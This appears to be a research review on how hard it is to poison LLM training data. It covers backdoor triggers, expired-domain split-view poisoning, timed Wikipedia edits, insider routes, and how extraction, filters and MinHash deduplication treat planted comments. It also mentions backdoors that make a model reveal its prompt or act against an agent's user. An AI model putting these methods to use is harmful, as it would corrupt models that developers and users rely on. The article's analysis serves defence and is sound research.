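# Why data poisoning attacks on large language models are hard to carry out in practice

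## What a poisoning attack on a language model has to achieve

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces its use against deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers put digital stickers on stop signs in a set of training images and so taught an image classifier to misread them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, look like an easier target because they learn from more text than any staff could read, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of ten risks to language-model applications, warns that the danger is greatest with unverified outside data.

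Most laboratory experiments place the poison directly in the training set, so they do not show that real attacks are easy. An attacker who posts a sentence on a web page still needs it to reach the training set and then change how the finished assistant behaves. How much the skipped step matters is disputed, and judging it requires some idea of how developers build these models.

### How developers make a language model

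A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

Commercial developers disclose little about the text they use. In its public summary of GPT-5.5's training content under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI selects the form's highest size band, more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and lists public data, partner data, synthetic data and human-generated text. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, documents a pair of open models much more fully. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code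 and reference works. Removing duplicates alone had cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The team then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen for quality, a step called midtraining, and finally on a batch of long documents.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text; it does not reliably answer questions or follow orders. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps:

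- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model prompts paired with the answers that the developer wants. Where the prompts are instructions, researchers also call this instruction tuning.
- Preference learning uses pairs of answers and a judgement of which is better. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements and its scores steer the training. In another, direct preference optimization (DPO), the pairs adjust the model directly.
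- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model problems whose solutions a program can check, such as code that must pass a test, and rewards the attempts that succeed.

The amount of data falls sharply over the stages of training. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, then 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR. The data for later stages is also harder for outsiders to alter. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks, but that developers often check this data by hand, whereas they cannot check all of a pretraining collection. The two kinds of data can overlap, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples into their midtraining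 mix.

After training, the developer or a customer deploys the model in a product. The weights usually stay fixed at this point, but the prompt can contain more than the user's question, such as standing instructions from the operator, worked examples that steer the model (in-context learning) or documents that a search system has fetched (retrieval). Some customers also fine-tune the model further on their own data.

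### Backdoors, triggers and measures of success

Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a situation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor. They resumed pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model, on data that included some poisoned examples. The resulting model still continued English text in English, but switched to German when the trigger appeared in the prompt.

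The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the model answers 90 of 100 triggered prompts in German, the ASR is 90%. The ASR alone can mislead, because a model that answered every prompt in German would score 100%, but its developer would quickly notice. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a string that resembles the trigger. A backdoor is concerning only if all three are high.

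The amount of poison in an attack can be stated as a poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of all training data, or as a poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents or examples. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each, a million tokens in all. In a training set of a billion tokens, the poisoning rate is 0.1%. In a set the size of Olmo 3's, it is about 0.00002%, although the attacker has done the same work. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the set.

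Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently, as Fendley and colleagues complain. Some call an attack stealthy when the poison is hard to detect, others when there is merely little of it. The double meaning of "poisoning" itself is a more serious problem for judging how difficult attacks are. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model using their own procedure. In what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished, compromised model. This attacker never has to get past a web crawler or a filter, so successful model poisoning is little evidence of how hard it is to poison a model from outside.

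### What attackers might want

The simplest aim is a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest a use that is not clearly malicious, in which publishers put the trigger on their own pages so that AI systems that retrieve those pages fail to produce anything useful from them. Researchers favor this aim partly because gibberish is easy to measure, even in a model that has had no post-training.

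Belief manipulation shifts what a model asserts or prefers. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favour one brand of printer over another, or claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Because the attack needs no trigger, anyone who asks about the subject may see the planted view, which widens the harm but also gives the developer more chances to notice it. They counted an attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer than to the alternative. This is a lenient test, because a small lead in probability can pass it without changing most of the answers that users read.

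A third possible aim is to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The developer's later safety training is meant to prevent this, so it counteracts this kind of attack more directly than one that makes the model prefer certain printers. Zhang and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model repeat its confidential prompt.

The newest target is the agent, a model whose outputs a program carries out as actions, such as commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether poison in the pretraining data alone could lead an agent to take a harmful action on its user's machine. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the action, reasoning that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This choice makes a large difference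 to the reported ASR. If a single try worked 5% of the time and the tries were independent, at least one of 32 would work about 81% of the time. Both figures are valid, so an ASR means little without the number of tries per prompt.

### The chain of conditions

For poison on the web to achieve any of these aims, several steps must succeed in order. A crawler must collect the text, which must then survive the extraction, filtering and deduplication that turn raw pages into training data. The model must learn the intended behaviour from the text and retain it through all later training on clean data. Finally, the behaviour must appear in use without the developer having noticed it beforehand. OWASP stresses that a backdoor may leave the model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing would not detect it.

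Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put the first part of the chain into a formula. For a given route of attack and a given curation pipeline, the inclusion probability of a planted text is

P(included) = P(page is open to planting) × P(crawl and extraction capture the text, if planted) × P(filters keep it, if captured).

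Each factor after the first is conditional, meaning it covers only the cases that got through the previous step. The table uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Condition | Invented chance | What the chance applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler collects the text | 20% | each planted page |
| The text survives cleaning | 30% | each planted page |
| The model learns the behaviour, given enough pages | 50% | the whole attempt |
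| The behaviour persists through later training | 40% | the whole attempt |
| It appears in use and nobody has caught it before | 50% | the whole attempt |

No single obstacle here is severe, but multiplying the five probabilities gives only a 0.6% chance of overcoming all of them. This reasoning underlies the view that poisoning is hard in practice, and the arithmetic itself is correct.

The trouble is that the first two chances apply to each page separately, as the right-hand column shows, and an attacker can try many pages. Graf and colleagues point out that getting n poisoned documents into the final training set, with an inclusion probability of p, requires attempting about n/p pages. With the invented figures p is 6%, so 100 surviving documents require some 1,700 attempts. If a program can make those attempts for next to nothing, collection and cleaning add to the attacker's costs but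 are no longer much of a barrier. The remaining chances multiply to 50% × 40% × 50%, or 10%, nearly seventeen times the first answer. By the same logic, Graf and colleagues treat a measured inclusion probability of only about 0.13% for planted web comments as a practical threat.

But repetition helps only where the attempts can fail independently. A filter that detects what all the planted pages have in common removes all of them, and where p is zero, no number of attempts will succeed. Graf and colleagues found such a case in automatically placed advertisements, whose content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. A large campaign also leaves more traces to find. The last three conditions in the table are much harder to retry, because each new attempt requires another company to train another model, on a schedule the attacker does not set and with results the attacker may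 not be able to see. Text that stays online could enter the training data of several successive models, so even these conditions allow some slow repetition.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step can also mislead because the chance at one step depends on the kind of poison that passed the step before. Text bland enough to survive a filter may or may not be poor at teaching the behaviour. The survival rate of one kind of text in one experiment, multiplied by the learning rate of another kind in a second experiment, therefore does not give the odds of any actual attack.

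### The case that poisoning is impractical

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, a position paper by He, Xing and colleagues (February 2025), makes the clearest case that the chain defeats most attackers. Its two arguments correspond roughly to the beginning and end of the chain.

An attacker first needs access to the data. Studies of poisoning, He and colleagues argue, assume this access and seldom show how an attacker would get it. Developers keep their training sets private and clean the data they crawl. As an example, He and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose pretraining text goes through safety filters, text cleaning, and both rule-based and model-based quality filters. Developers also supervise the creation of instruction and preference data. Customers who fine-tune a model collect their own data in quantities small enough to inspect, and companies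 can protect the databases behind retrieval systems with access controls and encryption.

The second argument is that an attacker who poisons one stage does not control the data or algorithms of later stages. Preference learning may dilute or overwrite what the attacker planted during instruction tuning, and in-context examples may suppress what is left when someone uses the model. The effects of poisoning lasted better in older machine-learning systems, which had one round of training and one of testing.

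To support the first argument, He and colleagues tabulated the access that earlier studies assumed the attacker had. Partial access to data means the attacker can add some poisoned samples or modify some of the clean ones, while full access means complete control of the data. The number of studies in each of their categories is as follows.

| Stage attacked | Partial data access, no model access | Full data access, no model access | Full access to data and model |
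|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction tuning | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Downstream fine-tuning | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| In-context examples | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In all 30 entries (one study appears three times), the attacker has at least partial access to data. The last three rows include attacks on material in the prompt or in an external store, which don't change the model's weights and so aren't data poisoning in the strict sense. Partial access is also a very broad category, covering both a stranger who can post on a public website and an insider who can write into the dataset, whose chances of success are quite different. At least one classification is doubtful. He and colleagues list the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024) under pretraining, but Zhang and colleagues object that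 all the poisoning took place after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. If Zhang and colleagues are right, their own study is the only one in the table on pretraining poisoning.

The access argument shows only that earlier work had not proved the attacker's access to be realistic. He et al. conclude that the assumption is "not properly and sufficiently justified", which is a weaker claim than that access is hard, and new measurements could settle the question either way. The argument is strong for private instruction and preference data but weaker for pretraining, where by their own account most of the text comes from the web. Developers filter this text for quality and safety, but the filters may miss poison that is neither badly written nor visibly unsafe. The second argument is limited in a similar way, since uncertainty about later stages makes an attack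 unreliable but not impossible, and an attacker whose attempts take little effort may accept that unreliability.

He and colleagues concede much of this. They call for studies of practical attacks, which would show both that poison can enter a real pipeline and that its effects last. They mention work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) on the periodic Wikipedia snapshots that feed many training sets, and the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the workforce that labels preference data. They also want experiments to follow poison from the stage where it enters to the deployed model, and they expect an attack under these conditions to be "hard to conduct".

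Souly and colleagues took a contrary view in October 2025. They argued that a small and nearly fixed number of documents, 250 in their experiments, may be enough to plant a backdoor however much clean data surrounds them. If so, a growing training set gives attackers more places to plant text without weakening the effect of what they plant. However, the experiments put the poison straight into the training data, so they don't show who could get it there.

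## Who can put text into the training data

An outside attacker has to find a source that the developer uses and that accepts text from strangers, so the difficulty depends on who controls each source.

The composition of open training corpora gives an idea of which sources matter. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents an English corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. About 81% of them come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages. Code from GitHub supplies 13%, Reddit posts 3% and scientific papers 2%, while public-domain books and Wikipedia together supply about a third of a percent. Later open corpora look similar. Over 95% of the pretraining data in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) comes from the web. Common Crawl provides 76% of the tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used for the main stage of training Olmo 3, and scientific PDFs provide nearly 14%.

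Most of this text therefore comes from places where members of the public can publish. But publishing a new page gives an attacker much less power than altering a page that many people already trust, and neither ensures that the text reaches a particular model.

### Open web crawls

Graf and colleagues divide control of a web crawl among three parties: site owners decide whether outsiders can post, crawler operators decide what to collect, and model developers decide what to keep. An attacker has little or no direct say in the last two decisions. But an attacker who owns a website doesn't need anyone's permission to post there, and Zhang and colleagues note that anyone can "dump a billion tokens of arbitrary content" on their own site. Many site owners also let visitors comment on their pages.

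Timing also limits the attacker. Common Crawl stores its copies as dated snapshots, 97 of them by February 2024, and Soldaini and colleagues built the web part of Dolma from 25 snapshots made between 2020 and 2023. Text that an attacker posts today cannot reach a model whose developer uses only older snapshots. But a site owner who deletes a planted passage does not remove it from the snapshots that already contain it.

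Checking a crawl for tampering is difficult because there is no trusted original to compare it with. Web pages change all the time for innocent reasons, and nobody reviews the changes. Dataset builders could trust content only if it appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. This remains a suggestion, and it would also discard much accurate information that only one site has published.

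### Datasets published as lists of links

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) is the founding study of access to training data, and He and colleagues cite it when discussing Wikipedia. In it, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether anyone could modify the training data in practice. They assumed an attacker who has little money or skill and no inside knowledge, but can change what a small number of web addresses return.

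An attacker may be able to poison a dataset that consists of links. Many collections of captioned images take this form because storing and redistributing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy or copyright problems. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever registers them next controls what the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

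"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains; in COYO-700M the figure was 1.51%. Some expired domains are not for sale at a reasonable price, but controlling at least 0.01% of either dataset would have cost no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M, which came out during the research, was vulnerable from the day of its release. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and by then $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of the images.

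Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests to see whether anyone was still downloading the datasets. Using strict criteria to separate dataset users from ordinary crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images and leaving the captions unchanged. An image-recognition model trained on the altered copy misclassified the targeted image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image more than 90% of the time.

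Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none in the two datasets they checked. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

The $60 split-view poisoning attack mainly affects language models that also learn from images. Dolma and similar corpora contain the text itself, so every user receives the same copy, and buying an expired domain cannot change it. The finding still shows that a dataset can be widely used for years without anyone checking that its contents have stayed the same.

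Dataset maintainers can counter this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and any change to the file produces a different string, so the user's software can discard images that no longer match their hashes. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with such hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added hash verification as an option in img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they received.

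Hash checks have not been fully adopted. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the study still had no hashes. Two older collections of face photographs had them, but nearly all the download scripts in circulation did not check them. Strict checking also discards harmless images, because it cannot distinguish a malicious change from an innocent one such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would have lost over 60% of the images still available.

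### Wikipedia snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes twice a month. The snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer corrects the article shortly afterwards. An attacker who knew roughly when an article would be copied could edit it just before then, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

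"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia. The researchers used only past records because they considered it unethical to make test edits. Wikipedia's articles were copied into snapshots in a regular order, and the researchers could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. They also found that about 32% of volunteers' reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They combined these two findings to produce the estimate.

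The 6.5% figure is the average chance, across all articles, that a single well-timed edit would survive into the snapshot, so poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would mean editing every article in it. Carlini and colleagues call the estimate conservative because they made pessimistic assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt per article. But they left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which they concede would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. An attack that needs only a handful of edits is much more plausible than one that needs hundreds of thousands.

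Other languages may be more exposed. The estimates for the 35 non-English editions in the analysis ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copying more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots:

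- Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period. With 24 hours of copying and an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker did not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.
- It could hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

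Neither would catch an edit that looks correct to a human reader, and both work less well for articles that few people watch. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot procedure in response.

The 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker could reach this way is about 0.009% of the Dolma training set. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply only 4.3 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 0.14%. Souly and colleagues give a figure of about 0.27%, which is about thirty times too high. The mistake seems to go back to Zhang and colleagues, who put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data, apparently taking the number of billions for a percentage. Developers often repeat Wikipedia during training, which raises its effective share, but they would have to repeat it about thirty times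 to reach 0.27%.

Graf and colleagues give a much lower figure, 0.067%, for Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They measured all of Wikipedia as a proportion of documents, whereas Souly and colleagues estimated the part an attacker could alter as a proportion of tokens. The unit makes no difference in the original Dolma, where Wikipedia makes up 0.14% of both documents and tokens. Corpus size does affect the share, and the pool for Dolma 3 contains 9.7 billion web documents, compared with 3.7 billion in Dolma.

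| Corpus | Unit | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | tokens | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Dolma | documents | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| OLMo 2 mix | tokens | 0.09% | 0.006% |
| Dolma 3 | documents | 0.067% | 0.004% |

The correction weakens one argument that poisoning is practical. Zhang and colleagues considered their usual poisoning rate of 0.1% achievable. To reach that rate through Wikipedia alone, an attacker would have to replace about 70% of the Wikipedia text in Dolma. In the OLMo 2 mix, replacing all of it would not be enough. But if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, Wikipedia's small share of the training data offers little protection. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents sufficed, a tiny fraction of the roughly 6.2 million Wikipedia documents in Dolma. The obstacle would then be Wikipedia's moderators rather than its size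 relative to the web.

### Licensed text, synthetic text and conversations

He and colleagues' claim that attackers lack access is most convincing for text that a developer buys or commissions. An outsider cannot add an article to a newspaper's archive without getting past its editors or breaking into its systems. But if a developer licenses posts from a discussion forum, members of the public wrote them, and the forum's moderators are the only check on what they wrote.

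Synthetic text, which a model generates for use in training, looks safer still because the developer chooses both the model and its instructions. The developer has less control when the model rewrites existing web pages. Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting on several kinds of planted text. The rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to cause gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims in their belief-manipulation examples survived. A faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim, so developers who rewrite web text are still partly exposed to poison planted on the web.

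If a developer trains on conversations with users, they are the most direct route into the training data, because anyone with an account can send text to the developer without relying on a crawler. However, the attacker writes only one side of each conversation, and the developer chooses which conversations to use. The developer can also link conversations to accounts, which makes a large campaign easier to notice than one spread over unrelated websites. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues measured this route, so its difficulty is largely conjecture.

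### What provenance and signatures can prove

Several security measures aim to establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. A provenance record lists the origin of each item and what has happened to it since. A digital signature is harder to forge than a plain hash, because anyone who alters a file can compute a new hash for it, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. Developers can also accept data only from suppliers they have vetted. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies recommended measures of this kind in their 2025 guidance on AI data security.

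These measures protect data after collection. They would stop someone from altering a dataset on a server or substituting a false copy during a download. They don't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the crawler reached it, because the recorded address will be correct and the signature will show that the text hasn't changed since it was collected.

Records of where text came from can still help against that kind of poison if developers act on them. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive crawls to flag text that visitors recently added, but they did not test either idea. After discovering a planted passage, developers can also use a good record to trace it and find other text from the same source, although a model may already have learned from the passage by then.

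Insiders are harder to defend against. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume that the people who maintain datasets, make snapshots and write download tools are honest. A dishonest maintainer could change the list of links and publish matching hashes. To reduce this dependence on trust, Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of what each dataset contains, modelled on the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. A log would expose a maintainer who gave one victim a special version. It would not by itself expose poison in the version that everyone receives, but it would let many people examine the same data.

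An employee of the developer is even better placed to poison the data, having legitimate access to it and knowing the filters and the training schedule. Signing the dataset doesn't help if the employee has already added the text. Limiting who may write to the data, logging every change and requiring a second person to approve it can help, but a few hundred documents among billions would still be easy to overlook. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples could also add poisoned text. Souly and colleagues mention this route but note that its practical feasibility has been studied less.

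### What secrecy hides, and from whom

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, and Soldaini et al. point out that this includes companies that release their models' weights, such as Meta with Llama 2. He et al. count this secrecy among the attacker's difficulties, and it does make some attacks harder. Split-view poisoning requires the dataset's list of links, and an attacker who doesn't know which sites a developer favours may waste most of their effort.

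Secrecy is less of an obstacle to an attacker who spreads text widely. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' analysis does not know which pages a developer will collect, and accepts that most attempts will fail. An attacker can also reasonably guess that a large model was trained on Wikipedia and much of Common Crawl, whatever else its developer keeps private. An open recipe also lets the attacker study the filters in advance. Graf and colleagues warn that developers of open models may be more exposed for this reason, but say that how much the extra information helps an attacker remains to be analysed.

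Secrecy also keeps out people who might find the poison. Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because they move second and can inspect the data and the model at leisure after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. With a closed corpus, only the developer's own staff can inspect the data this way. In their survey *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that poor transparency about the origins of data makes the risks worse, though they do not measure the effect. Openness also lets outsiders catch errors such as the mistaken 0.27% figure, which anyone can check against the token counts that Soldaini and colleagues published. Nobody outside the company can do the same for a commercial model, so He and colleagues' argument about access is hard to verify for the models where it is supposed to be strongest.

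### Websites that block crawlers

Site owners can also keep their text out of the training data. According to Graf and colleagues, many sites block automated crawlers through legal agreements, limits on how many pages one address may request, or robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. They do not say how many sites do this, and some blocks are weaker than others. Robots.txt is only a request. Carlini and colleagues put one on the domains they had bought, but noted that the tools people use to download datasets distributed as lists of links ignore it.

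Blocking crawlers keeps a site's own pages from becoming a route for poison, but it may harm the rest of the training data. Owners with valuable text have the most reason to block crawlers, whereas an attacker wants to be crawled. If a crawl covers a million pages, ten of them planted, and blocking then removes half of the honest pages, the attacker's share doubles from 0.001% to 0.002%, although the number of planted pages is still ten. Losing well-edited sites could also leave fewer pages that contradict a planted claim.

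A developer can make up for some of the loss of reputable sites by paying publishers for access. The origin of text that publishers supply under contract is easier to verify than that of crawled text. The remaining open web text would still need filtering, and with fewer reputable sites in it, the developer would depend more on how well its filters work.

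## What data cleaning removes, and the odds that planted text survives

Developers discard most of the text that web crawlers collect. Ettinger et al. started with 252.6 billion web documents when they built Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, and about 1.2% of that number reached the final mix. He et al. list this kind of cleaning as one reason poisoning is hard. But developers designed the filters to remove spam, menus and repetition, so the filters catch planted text only when it resembles these or appears on a page that does.

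Developers who publish their methods clean web text in much the same way. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a typical pipeline that extracts each page's main text, identifies its language, applies quality rules and then removes near-duplicates. Newer pipelines add a classifier that scores quality. To see what each step does, suppose an attacker plants a 40-word comment beneath a 1,000-word blog post about gardening.

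### Extracting the text

A crawler stores a blog post as HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page. It mixes the article with menus, footers, scripts and advertising slots. An extraction program is designed to keep only the text a reader would want.

Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but its cruder extraction method leaves in much of the clutter. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, a paper from the company BluBridge, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) compared this text with the output of three extraction programs. Models trained on the ready-made text averaged 40.6% on a set of standard tests, while models trained on the programs' output averaged 44% to 45%. Most large pipelines therefore start from the HTML, according to *FLUX* (2026), which presents another such pipeline.

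Extraction removes any poison in the parts of a page that the program discards, which sometimes include the comments. The choice of program also affects how much text survives later. After filtering, Gowtham and colleagues had 50% of the tokens left with jusText, 43% with Trafilatura and 19% with Resiliparse. *FLUX*, however, reports that Resiliparse keeps more text than Trafilatura, though the quality is somewhat lower. Both accounts can be true if later filters remove much of the extra text. Dolma 3 also uses Resiliparse, so survival rates measured on that pipeline may not hold for developers who use a different extraction program.

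### Blocklists, language and simple rules

A URL blocklist is a list of web addresses whose pages the developer will not use. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a large open collection of web text, uses one to remove adult content, and Ettinger and colleagues use one to remove both adult content and spam. A blocklist can stop poisoned text on sites with a bad reputation, but not in a comment on a reputable site such as a gardening blog.

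Next, a small classifier estimates the language of each page, and FineWeb keeps only pages that score at least 0.65 for English. This step can also remove poison that is mostly gibberish. But the score applies to the whole page, so 40 strange words below 1,000 words of ordinary English should barely change it.

The next rules measure simple features of the text, such as its length, its proportion of symbols and how often its lines repeat. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that many web pages are machine-generated spam made of keyword lists, boilerplate or strings of special characters. Crawling errors also produce repetitive pages, and training on them can make a model behave strangely. The rules would catch a page that repeats one planted sentence hundreds of times or consists mainly of random characters.

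Gowtham and colleagues list how much text each of their rules removed from a sample of 3.6 billion tokens. A rule against repeated word sequences removed 13%, and rules about duplicated characters and line breaks removed 23% each. Limits on symbols and word length each removed well under 1%. The listed removals add up to more than the whole sample, so some must overlap, and the figures give only a rough ranking. Still, repetition seems to be a much more common reason for rejection than strange characters.

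Few filters remove text because of its meaning. For the first version of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained a classifier to find toxic sentences, and it marked about 1% of the data for removal. A filter like this might catch poison made of abusive or violent exchanges, but it isn't designed to remove a polite claim that one brand of printer is better than another.

### Removing duplicates

The same text appears many times in a crawl, because crawlers return to the same sites and sites copy from each other. Duplicates waste computation and make a model more likely to memorize particular passages. Exact copies are easy to find, since identical texts have identical hashes. Ettinger and colleagues removed 67% of their remaining documents this way.

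Near-copies, such as one article under two different headers, require a method called MinHash. A program first breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. It could then measure how similar two documents A and B are by comparing their sets of sequences:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two combined. Calculating it for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash replaces each document's set of sequences with a short signature. A hash function assigns a number to every sequence, and the program records only the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents record the same number only if they share that sequence. The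 chance that the recorded numbers match is therefore J.

One such comparison says little, so the program repeats the process with many hash functions. FineWeb uses 112 of them in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group agree. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 77% when s is 0.75 but only about 5% when s is 0.5.

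In the gardening example, the post contains 996 five-word sequences without the planted comment and 1,036 with it. The two versions are 96% similar, so the program will almost certainly keep only one. If the same comment appears beneath two unrelated posts of the same length, the pages share just 36 of their 2,036 different sequences, a similarity of less than 2%, and the program keeps both. MinHash therefore works well against an attacker who publishes hundreds of nearly identical pages, but does little to stop a short comment posted on many different pages.

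Deduplication can also affect whether a deleted comment stays in the training data. From each group of near-duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled version. If the blog's owner deletes the planted comment and the crawler returns before the developer's cutoff date, the clean page should replace the poisoned one. If the comment is still there on the last visit, the poisoned page replaces the earlier clean ones. FineWeb's developers deduplicate each crawl separately, because they found that deduplicating across all crawls produced worse text. Both versions of the page could therefore survive in their dataset.

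Ettinger and colleagues also remove long passages that recur across documents, keeping at least one copy of each. They aimed this step at repeated headers and footers, and it removed 14% of the remaining text. It could also remove copies of a long passage that an attacker had planted on many pages.

### Scoring quality

Much of the text that passes the rules is grammatical but not very informative. *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually known as DCLM, compared ways of cleaning web text and found that a small trained classifier selected good documents better than other methods did. The DCLM dataset contains only the top-scoring 10% of the documents that reach the classifier.

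The classifier's scores depend on its training examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes DCLM's good examples as a mixture of synthetic instruction-answer pairs and popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages. A document's score therefore measures how closely it resembles a helpful answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained a similar classifier for Dolma 3 and added chatbot conversations to the good examples.

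This kind of classifier tends to reject incoherent text and advertising copy, but it cannot distinguish a clear, true explanation from an equally clear but false one. It also scores the whole page, so the planted comment is more likely to pass when the article above it is well written.

A developer could ask a large language model to judge the content instead. Gowtham and colleagues tried a version of this by telling Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to rate documents from 0 to 5 and to treat misinformation as a sign of low quality. They then used the highly rated documents to train a smaller classifier that needed little enough computing power to run on every document. But they chose a different classifier for their final pipeline, because models trained on the documents it selected averaged 53.8% on standard tests, compared with 51.3% for the Llama-based classifier. Choosing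 filters this way gives developers little reason to favour one that resists poisoning, since a few hundred poisoned pages would hardly affect average test scores.

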